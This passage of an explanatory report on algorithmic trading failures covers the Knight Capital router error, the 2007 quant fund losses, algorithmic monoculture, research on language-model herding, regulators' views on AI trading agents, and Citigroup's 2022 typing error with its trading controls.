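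In testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Angel said that bad data had made the crash worse, but that firms will rationally refuse to build enough computer capacity to handle a surge of data that comes once a decade.

That leaves the market's rules, which did have obvious faults. To deal with placeholder quotes, the CFTC and SEC staff considered requiring market makers to bid near the current price, or dropping the requirement to quote all day so that nobody needed a placeholder. Either would prevent sales at a penny, but only the first would keep any buyers in the market. It would also force market makers to buy during a crash, and they would presumably charge for that risk by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices on ordinary days.

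In September 2010, the SEC approved more objective rules for cancelling trades and a trial of single-stock trading halts that applied on every exchange at once. A joint advisory committee of the SEC and the CFTC later recommended tougher standards for internalisers.

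## Knight Capital and the order router that nothing stopped

In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of connecting their systems to exchanges. The rule applied to Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, for about 45 minutes, one of Knight's programs bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. In its order against the firm, the SEC traced the error back to 2003. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

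### Parent and child orders

The program was an order router called SMARS. It received parent orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into smaller child orders to send to exchanges. If a parent order is for 500 shares and each child order is for 100, the router has to stop after five child orders are filled, so it needs a running count of the shares traded.

The router once had a function called Power Peg, which used such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the router could still run it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it for something else. This disconnected the counter from Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg because it no longer used the function, so nobody noticed the fault.

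In 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could join an NYSE program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. Each order for the program carried a yes-or-no flag that told the router to run the new code. Knight reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, and planned to delete Power Peg at the same time.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On the eighth server, the flag still activated Power Peg.

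### The morning of 1 August

Some of the flagged orders were for pre-market trading. From 8:01 a.m., these orders caused an internal system to send a group of Knight's staff e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The group received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read such messages when they arrived.

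When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

*Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that Knight employees and exchange officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers within minutes. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), NYSE officials phoned Knight at about 9:35 and several more times before deciding to shut the firm off. Knight's traders and supervisors could not locate the problem in their systems.

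Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. That code had kept those servers from running Power Peg. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they now activated Power Peg there too.

Trading volumes are consistent with a fault that spread. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared the NYSE's volume in all stocks with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above that average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third. The difference was largest at 9:58, when volume was about six times the usual level, and had almost disappeared by 10:15. The repair may explain part of the increase, but more flagged orders may also have arrived, and other firms may have traded more in response.

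Power Peg processed 212 parent orders. The router sent millions of child orders for them, which led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Each parent order led to about 19,000 executions on average. Nearly 1,500 executions took place every second, with an average size of about 100 shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would need to buy back.

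### Where the $460 million went

The SEC puts the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the router was out of control. Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* reports final losses of $457.6 million from the trading and $461.1 million in total.

Nanex, the data company that had blamed high-frequency traders for the Flash Crash, noticed that one way the router lost money was by alternately buying at the best offer and selling at the best bid (quoted in Martens, 2012). Each pair of trades lost the gap between the two prices, which was about 15 cents a share in the power company Exelon, and this could happen 40 times a second.

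This pattern can explain only a small part of the loss. If all 397 million shares had traded in such pairs, at 15 cents a pair, Knight would have lost about $30 million. It would also have ended the morning with no positions, because each purchase would have offset a sale.

Most of the loss must therefore have come from the positions. Knight's buying pushed prices up and its selling pushed them down, so it bought at high prices and sold at low ones. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that the stocks Knight bought most heavily rose by about 4% during the incident, and those it sold most heavily fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal. Knight could not wait for better prices to close its positions, and people briefed on the matter told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that Goldman Sachs had agreed to buy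 the unwanted shares at a discount. The total loss was about 7% of the combined value of the positions.

### Why Knight's controls missed it

Knight had several checks for erroneous orders, but they all ran before orders reached the router. The 212 parent orders were genuine and would have passed any such check. The error arose afterwards, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Comparing their quantities would have shown the problem almost immediately.

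One control, a price collar, did affect what the router sent. It limited buy orders to prices no more than 9.5% above the best offer, and sell orders to prices no more than 9.5% below the best bid, at the time the router received the order. The collar did not apply to orders, including the 212, that arrived before the opening and were meant for the NYSE's opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would have limited only the price of each order, so the router could have kept trading within the 9.5% band for as long as it ran.

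The unwanted shares went into an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within a second. Growth was probably slower at first, when only one server was at fault, but an automatic stop would still have acted very early. A $2 million position that lost 7% would have cost Knight about $140,000.

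Knight relied instead on people watching a monitoring tool called PMON. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account when the market opened. But PMON did not display the account's limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

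Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they were baffled, because trading firms typically have a kill switch, a control that disconnects a program from the market. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups shut down automatically when they hit a limit on profit and loss, but the router had no such control. The technology staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

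### What kind of failure was it?

The incident began as a component failure. Power Peg was supposed to stop when an order was complete, but it did not. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the costs of software failures, calls the case "a systemic breakdown of software engineering principles", where "systemic" refers to Knight's engineering practices rather than the market.

Within the firm, however, the fault came from a combination. Moving the counter in 2005 was harmless as long as nothing ran Power Peg. Reusing the flag in 2012 would have been harmless if Knight had deleted Power Peg everywhere, and probably not very serious if Power Peg had still had its counter:

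| | Power Peg still has its counter | Power Peg has lost its counter |
|---|---|---|
| Flag activates the new code | Orders fill as intended | Orders fill as intended |
| Flag activates Power Peg | Orders fill by an outdated method, then stop | Child orders continue without limit |

Both changes were reasonable, but Knight carried them out badly. Knight owned every part involved and could have tested them together, whereas neither bookseller could test its program with the other's. The SEC thought that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the disconnected counter, and that a second check of the 2012 installation could have prevented the incident.

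The router could build up these positions only because other firms' programs took the other side of its trades. A program that filled these orders was working correctly. An order includes a price and a quantity but not the reason for it, so a buyer who keeps paying the best offer might be a faulty router or a large fund trying to buy quickly.

The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) gives a different account, in which other companies' programs recognised the errors and began trading against Knight. Both accounts can be true of different programs, and the outcome for Knight is much the same. Anyone who suspected a mistake could expect prices to return to normal, and so had a reason to sell what Knight was buying. Martens cites sources who said some trading desks made a profit.

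The router sent child orders regardless of how many had already traded, whereas the fund's program in the Flash Crash set its pace by the market's volume. The router therefore did not need a feedback loop through the market to keep going. Other programs' reactions affected how much Knight lost but did not cause the flood of orders.

### The effect on everyone else

In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading volume and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. In 37 of those 75, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the volume. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reports that Wizzard Software rose from the previous day's close of $3.50 to above $14, while the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson fell 12%.

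Some traders got worse prices than they would have without Knight's error, and others got better ones. But the harm outlasted the price changes. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that the affected stocks became much less liquid. The gaps between bids and offers returned to normal after a day, but large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week. Knight's trades had nothing to do with news about the companies, so the episode is unusually good evidence of what such a shock does.

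The problem also spread to the options market, where the router had not been trading. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019) found that the gap between buying and selling prices for options on the affected stocks widened by as much as a third, and attributed this to uncertainty about the shares' liquidity. Market makers in options often hedge by trading the shares, so they face much the same difficulty as the ETF market makers did in the Flash Crash.

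### Why the whole market did not crash

Knight's unwanted positions were worth more than the $4.1 billion of futures that the fund sold on 6 May 2010. But the fund was only selling, whereas Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced, leaving a net position of about $350 million, roughly a twelfth of the fund's order. Arbitrage programs spread a fall in index futures to hundreds of shares at once, but a rise in 80 stocks and a fall in 74 others largely cancel out in an index. The SEC describes no control that kept Knight's two sides balanced, so the balance may have been luck. If most of the positions had been sales, the effect on the wider market could have been much worse.

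In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), SEC chair Mary Schapiro gave some credit to circuit breakers adopted after the Flash Crash, which she said had halted trading in individual stocks whose prices moved sharply. The halts may have limited the damage in those stocks, but they did not stop the router, because they responded to a stock's price rather than a firm's behaviour. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, expected regulators to consider halts based on unusually heavy volume instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012).

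Schapiro also said that clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty. The Daily Maverick reports that the NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30% from the open. Firms that had traded with Knight in the other stocks kept their trades, so they did not face the risk of cancellation that had discouraged buyers in the Flash Crash. Knight had to bear the loss, and Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes her as saying there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from its mistake.

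### The rescue and the SEC's case

Knight's shares fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days. The brokerage E-Trade and the fund company Vanguard temporarily stopped sending it orders. Knight Capital (2012) said the loss had led to a crisis of confidence and a shortage of cash that would have threatened its ability to operate. On 6 August a group of investors put $400 million into Knight. A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle* lists the brokerage TD Ameritrade and the trading firm Getco among them, and reports that the investors then owned about 73% of Knight.

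Knight merged with Getco in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. Virtu Financial, another trading firm, bought KCG in 2017 for about $1.4 billion.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's case, the agency's first under the Market Access Rule. The penalty equaled a little more than one minute of the losses. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

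The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule by failing to block erroneous orders just before they left the router, and by failing to link its firm-wide financial limits to an automatic stop. It also criticised Knight's review of its own compliance before the rule took effect in July 2011. Staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 Joyce signed the annual certification that the rule required, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

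Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data for a weekend exercise and then mistakenly kept using it to generate quotes after the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to a list of steps for such exercises, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

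## Programs that act alike and sell together

Knight's faulty router was a single program, and much of the market kept trading normally. A market is in more danger when many firms' programs make the same decision at the same moment. The programs don't have to react to one another for this to happen. One event can trigger them all if they read the same news feed, follow the same strategy or run on the same AI model.

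### Ten programs and one signal

Suppose ten firms each run a program that sells its holdings on one day in ten. If the programs sell independently, the chance that all ten sell on any given day is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, which is about once in 27 million years. If all ten follow the same signal, they all sell together on one day in ten.

Most real programs fall somewhere in between. In the middle row of this table, each program flips a coin every day to decide whether to follow the shared signal or a private one. Each signal is "sell" one day in ten.

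| How the programs decide | Average number selling per day | Chance that at least five sell | Chance that all ten sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 0.16% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Shared signal half the time | 1 | 7.4% | About 1 in 3,900 |
| Shared signal always | 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 |

Each program sells equally often in all three rows. The rows differ only in whether the firms sell on the same days, so a firm could test its own program for years without noticing which row described its situation.

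Adding more programs helps much less than one might expect. If n programs each sell one day in ten, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), the share of programs that sells on a given day has this variance:

variance = 0.09 × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the share typically differs from its average of 10%. For independent programs, going from 10 firms to 1,000 cuts the standard deviation from 9.5 percentage points to 0.95. In the middle row, where ρ is 0.25, the same increase cuts it only from 17 points to 15. The number of firms in a market is therefore a poor guide to how likely they are to sell together.

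### The quantitative funds of August 2007

From 6 to 9 August 2007, several of the most successful US hedge funds reported record losses. Most were quantitative market-neutral funds, which use computer models to buy shares that look cheap and sell short a similar value of shares that look expensive. When the whole market rises or falls, the gains and losses on the two sets of shares should roughly cancel out.

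*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) collects press reports of the losses. One Highbridge fund had lost 18% by 8 August, Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20% that month, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. In an earlier paper, Khandani and Lo quote Goldman's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the bell curve, nobody should see even one such move in the lifetime of the universe, so the funds' risk models must have been wrong. Rothman, an investment bank analyst, suggested that the models had not allowed for quantitative funds "becoming our own asset class", whose members all lose money together.

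Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that at least one large fund sold its portfolio in a hurry, probably to raise cash or reduce its borrowing. The sale moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio, and those funds' losses forced them to sell too.

An invented example shows how much the number of similar funds matters. A fund has $100 million of investors' capital and borrows to hold $800 million of shares. Its risk rule limits its holdings to eight times its capital. If prices fall by 1%, the fund loses $8 million. Its capital drops to $92 million, which lowers its limit to $736 million. It still holds $792 million of shares, so it has to sell $56 million.

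If each $100 million of sales lowers prices by 0.15%, one fund's sale causes a further fall of 0.084%, and the loop gain is 0.084. The process fades almost at once, after a total fall of 1.1%. If ten such funds hold the same shares, they sell $560 million together and the loop gain is 0.84. The gain falls as the funds shrink, but prices still drop by about 3.8% in total, and each fund loses roughly 27% of its capital instead of the 9% it would lose alone. The risk rule is the same in both cases, and a fund that tested it without accounting for the others would find it prudent.

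Real market-neutral funds also had to buy back the shares they had sold short. This pushed up the prices of those shares, so similar funds lost on both sides of their portfolios. A share index would show little of this because the purchases and sales would largely cancel out, as Knight's did.

Khandani and Lo could not see any fund's positions, so they built five portfolios of their own from large and medium-sized US companies. Three favoured shares that were cheap relative to the company's assets, earnings or cash flow. The other two, the momentum portfolios, favoured companies whose share price or earnings had been rising. During July the first three steadily lost money while the momentum portfolios gained, as one would expect if somebody was already selling cheap shares and buying back expensive ones.

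Khandani and Lo then used about 805 million trades from July to September to simulate a simple market maker that bought shares that had just fallen and sold those that had just risen. The strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it. Traders who could hold their positions for longer did better. Khandani and Lo infer that real market makers cut back from 8 August, much as buyers later withdrew in the Flash Crash.

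The simulations point to two bursts of selling, one on 1 August from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. and a longer one on 6 August from the opening until 1 p.m. Both began with financial stocks. On 10 August the strategies recovered much of their value. This rebound is good evidence for the unwind hypothesis, because there is no particular reason for prices to recover within days if they fell on bad news about companies.

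The evidence is still indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses "speculative, tentative". Nobody has publicly identified the first seller, and risk managers may have ordered some of the sales that programs carried out. In 2007 Khandani and Lo assumed that some insiders knew what had happened. A year later they thought that even the people directly involved might not have understood it, because each fund knew only its own portfolio.

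Funds with similar strategies don't always fall together. In *A Policymaker’s View of Financial Stability*, Cook (2025), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that hedge funds' share of US government bonds grew from 4.6% in early 2021 to 10.3% in early 2025, mostly because the funds borrowed heavily to bet on small price gaps between related securities. Cook said that funds abandoned one such bet in the turmoil of April 2025, but another, between bonds and bond futures, survived because the funds could still borrow. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes a milder repeat of 2007 in which hedge funds' reduced borrowing helped push up French government bond yields but had little effect on other markets.

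### A false headline and automatic liquidations

In August 2007 the funds shared a strategy, and their losses spread through prices over several days. Programs that share a signal can move prices faster. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, which cut the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion, according to Reuters data. Prices recovered within minutes, once it was clear the report was false.

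Some trading firms already used software that scanned news and social media for words such as "explosion". A program that sold in response to the false post on the Associated Press account did what its owner intended, since the agency is normally reliable. People read the post too, and other programs would have sold because prices were falling. Public data cannot show how much of the drop came from each group.

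Waiting for a second source works as a precaution only if that source is independent. If another outlet repeats the post, a program that requires two reports will have two, though both come from one hacked account. In the ten-program example, this would be like giving each program a private signal that copied the shared one.

A shared rule about when to sell can have a similar effect. Crypto exchanges let traders bet on prices with borrowed money and close a position automatically when its losses have nearly used up the trader's stake. A trader who puts up $10 towards $100 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange sells before that point. When traders bought at similar prices and borrowed a similar share of the money, the exchange sells their bitcoin at similar prices, whatever they think it is worth.

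On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell by more than a tenth. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in positions that exchanges forcibly closed within about 24 hours. The figure measures the size of the positions, not the traders' losses, and it relies on incomplete reports from the exchanges. It also can't show how much the forced sales added to the fall in prices, since many holders would have sold on the tariff news anyway.

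### Monoculture

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown over a wide area, which one disease can destroy. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models or data, so their errors coincide. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that this can do harm even without a shock comparable to a crop disease, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

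Their model concerns hiring, and a simplified version shows how this works. Two firms each want to hire one person from a long list of applicants. One applicant is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm has its own reviewer, who picks out the outstanding applicant 50% of the time. An algorithm that both firms can buy does so 70% of the time. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first, and each reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's. When the algorithm misses the outstanding applicant, it misses for every firm that uses it. The chances of hiring that applicant are:

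| | Firm 2 uses the algorithm | Firm 2 uses its own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 35% each | Firm 1: 52.5%, firm 2: 32.5% |
| Firm 1 uses its own reviewer | Firm 1: 32.5%, firm 2: 52.5% | 37.5% each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both buy it, and both end up with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% they would have had with their own reviewers. When both use the same algorithm, they no longer have a second reviewer who might spot an applicant the first missed.

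The outstanding applicant gets a job most often, 85% of the time, when only one firm uses the algorithm. But the firm with the reviewer would gain by switching to the algorithm. If the algorithm found the right person more than 75% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it than using their reviewers. In a financial market, the overlooked applicant might correspond to a share that stays mispriced because every program values it in the same way.

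Firms could try to avoid the problem by buying AI models from different companies, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two sets of test results and a task of screening job applicants. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

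Models from the same company, or with the same design, tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models also made similar errors even when their makers and designs differed. This is worrying because those are the models firms most want to use.

In a market, agreement on the same wrong answer matters most. If one program wrongly sells and another wrongly buys, their errors partly cancel, but if both wrongly sell, they push the price down together. Correlated errors on exam questions may not carry over to trading, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, including people, and two firms that use similar models may give them different data, instructions and risk limits. It is a reasonable guess that correlated exam errors lead to correlated selling, but Kim and colleagues did not test it.

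### Do language models follow the herd?

Economists use "herding" to mean ignoring one's own information to do what others are doing. It can be rational. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out good or bad, and each trader has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. One trader has a bad tip but sees two others buy. If both bought because of their own tips, the three tips are two good and one bad, which makes the share 70% likely to be good. The trader should then buy too, unless the first two purchases have raised the price enough to remove the profit.

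In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee gave language models a version of an experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals in 2009. The models relied mainly on their private information and herded less than people had. According to Blockworks' *Thursday Links*, the models made the rational choice 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding.

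This result is the best evidence against the fear that AI traders will herd, but it has important limits. Hansen and Lee could induce the models to herd in cases where herding is profitable by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. A trading firm would probably give its program much the same instruction.

The experiment's other limit is that it covers only herding, and programs can act alike for other reasons. An experiment on herding needs traders with different private information, because herding means ignoring that information to follow others. If ten firms give similar models the same company reports, all ten may sell without following one another, and the experiment does not test that case. In slides on the study, Lee (2026) lists model monoculture, market concentration and collusion as separate sources of correlated trading.

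*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a type of trading experiment in which people reliably produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value. But their final wealth varied less than people's does, which suggests that their strategies were more similar. Sharing a strategy is harmless while the strategy is right, as it mostly was in the experiment.

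*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also filled a simulated market with AI traders, and these did show human-like behaviour. The study suggests that regulators could steady such a market by putting guardrails in the traders' written instructions. If so, badly chosen instructions can presumably unsettle it.

Behaviour also depends on the kind of program. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which Q-learning programs were strongly biased towards pulling out early. Language models in the same situation were not, although they also failed to coordinate. Results from one kind of AI are therefore a poor guide to another, and a simulation of today's language models may be of little use in predicting how their successors will behave.

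Even if programs trade alike, the effect isn't always bad. Cook cites research in which high-frequency programs acting on a common signal made prices more volatile, and other research in which correlated trading helped prices reflect new information without adding volatility. When the signal is true, fast and similar reactions bring the price to the right level sooner. The false White House report did damage because the programs that trusted it all made the same mistake at once.

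### What officials expect from AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. Officials have become more worried about agents in finance over the past year. On 15 October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, though Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that he named herding as a possible future risk. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that by 12 November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

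The two statements are consistent, because the first was about the present and the second about what could happen. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, made the same distinction in the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*. Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond in similar ways to the same triggers, they could make a market under stress more volatile.

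Breeden described no case in which this had happened. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find the conditions that would produce it. They want to know which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and whether its objectives could include market stability as well as its owner's profit. Adding stability as an objective raises the same difficulty that market makers faced in the Flash Crash, because an agent that keeps buying to stabilize the market costs its owner money.

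Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, warned more specifically on 16 November 2026 that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt a whole market. The research on correlated errors supports the claim about similar responses, and the 2013 hoax shows that a manipulated input can move prices. But Barr also said that generative AI, which includes language models, was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

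Barr's other concern was bank deposits. An agent that manages a household's savings might notice a better interest rate, or signs that a bank is in trouble, and move the money without waiting for the household to act. If many agents watch for the same signs, a bank could lose deposits faster than it or its regulators can respond. Experts interviewed in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) doubted that this would happen soon, because of technical obstacles and because most depositors rarely move their money. The second reason may not hold once agents decide when to move it.

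The Financial Policy Committee said in its November report that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It also said that shared technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each one works as intended, which would be an interaction failure.

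The committee thinks agents have so far had limited use in the most important financial functions. Business Quarter cites an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so the share of firms that let an agent trade freely may be below 2%.

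Traders also expect the change to be slow. Those interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the survey gives their view some support for now.

Agents could still affect markets before they place any orders. Adrian (2026) told a central banking conference that models already drive a large share of trading in many markets, and that generative AI may help firms write, test and launch new strategies faster. Firms could also withdraw disappointing strategies faster. If many firms use the same few AI models to write their trading programs, the programs could resemble one another even though no language model is involved when they trade. The survey's categories of autonomy would not show this similarity.

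The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began a consultation on 10 June 2026 on how financial firms should adopt AI. It has since set out 12 practices, which according to Business Quarter cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These are mostly things a firm does to its own systems. In the ten-program example, every firm could follow such practices well without changing the chance that all ten programs sell together. To estimate that chance, someone would have to compare the programs across firms, or at least know which firms rely on the same models and data.

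## What circuit breakers, order limits and kill switches have stopped

The Financial Stability Board's practices apply mostly inside single firms, but markets also have safeguards that act on every trader at once. A safeguard can work inside a program, at the point where a firm's orders enter the market, or in the market itself, and its position affects which failures it can interrupt. A limit on one firm's orders doesn't adjust for what other firms are selling, and an exchange that halts trading in a share may not know whose program is at fault.

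| Where it acts | Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does | What it can interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Price cap | A calculated price above the cap | Posts the cap instead | Price rules that feed each other |
| Program | Output check | More orders going out than customers requested | Stops sending orders | A faulty program |
| Firm's gate | Order limit | An order that is too large or badly priced | Rejects the order | Typing errors, some faulty programs |
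| Firm's gate | Capital limit | Total exposure above a set amount | Blocks further orders | A faulty program that keeps trading |
| Firm's gate | Kill switch | A person's decision or an automatic threshold | Disconnects the program | A faulty program that keeps trading |
| Market | Price band | An order that would trade too far from recent prices | Prevents the trade | Sales at absurd prices in an empty order book |
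| Market | Halt | A large, fast price move | Stops trading for a set time | Selling that feeds on itself |
| Market | Trade cancellation | A ruling that a price was clearly wrong | Reverses the trade | Nothing, because it comes afterwards |

None of these safeguards makes programs less similar. When many programs sell on the same false signal, a halt can only give people time to discover that the signal is false.

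### Limits at the firm's gate

The main US rule for this stage is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule that Knight broke. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that brokers must have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. A capital threshold is crude, but it blocks orders that exceed it whatever the cause, whether a faulty program or a trader typing an extra zero.

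Such limits do little to stop orders that a firm intends and can afford. The fund that sold 75,000 E-mini contracts in 2010 meant to sell them, and the HFTs kept their positions small, so the limits would probably not have blocked their orders.

A kill switch is designed to stop one program that has gone wrong. It leaves the firm with any positions the program has already taken. Disconnecting a market maker also removes its bids, which affects other traders as the firms' own pauses did on 6 May 2010. A control that stops one faulty program can therefore worsen a failure caused by several programs interacting.

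British rules, as set out in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) against Citigroup, also require a firm to fully test and properly monitor its algorithmic trading systems, and to prevent them from contributing to a disorderly market. The duty to prevent disorder covers harm to other traders, but a firm can normally test only its own systems.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

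On the morning of 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order-entry system created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader checked the total in a field that should have shown the mistake, but a data feed was down, so the system used −1 as the value of the index and displayed −58 million. The trader saw the expected number and clicked "Execute".

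The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the value that each set of controls stopped:

| Stage | What happened | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, stopped $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Arrival at the trading system | Controls blocked seven more orders | $189 billion |
| Execution | Four controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | About $26 billion |
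| 9:10 a.m. | The trader cancelled the rest | None, but $1.4 billion had already traded |

Only about 0.3% of the basket traded, but that was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Within five minutes, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The order set off 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader can override. The system listed them all in one window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader overrode every soft block.

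One of the soft blocks, a $100 million limit on the whole basket, was the check best suited to this mistake. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on total basket size since 2013, but the London desk had none. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each company's shares, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million.

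Another control suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and they did not review it afterwards. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

The slow pace of the execution algorithm also limited the damage. It spread each order over the day according to the stock's past trading volume at each time of day. Its own sales could not change that past volume, so they did not make it sell faster, as may have happened with the fund's program in 2010.

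This gave the trader time to notice an unexpected position on a risk screen at 9:07 and, after several attempts, to cancel the orders three and a half minutes later. Neither of the two teams monitoring the trades had warned the trader. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team e-mailed the other team 20 minutes after the cancellation.

Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but had not followed an order through all of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority thought that an end-to-end test could have exposed the gaps. Like Knight, Citigroup controlled every system involved, so it could have run that test. The two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

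### From single-stock halts to price bands

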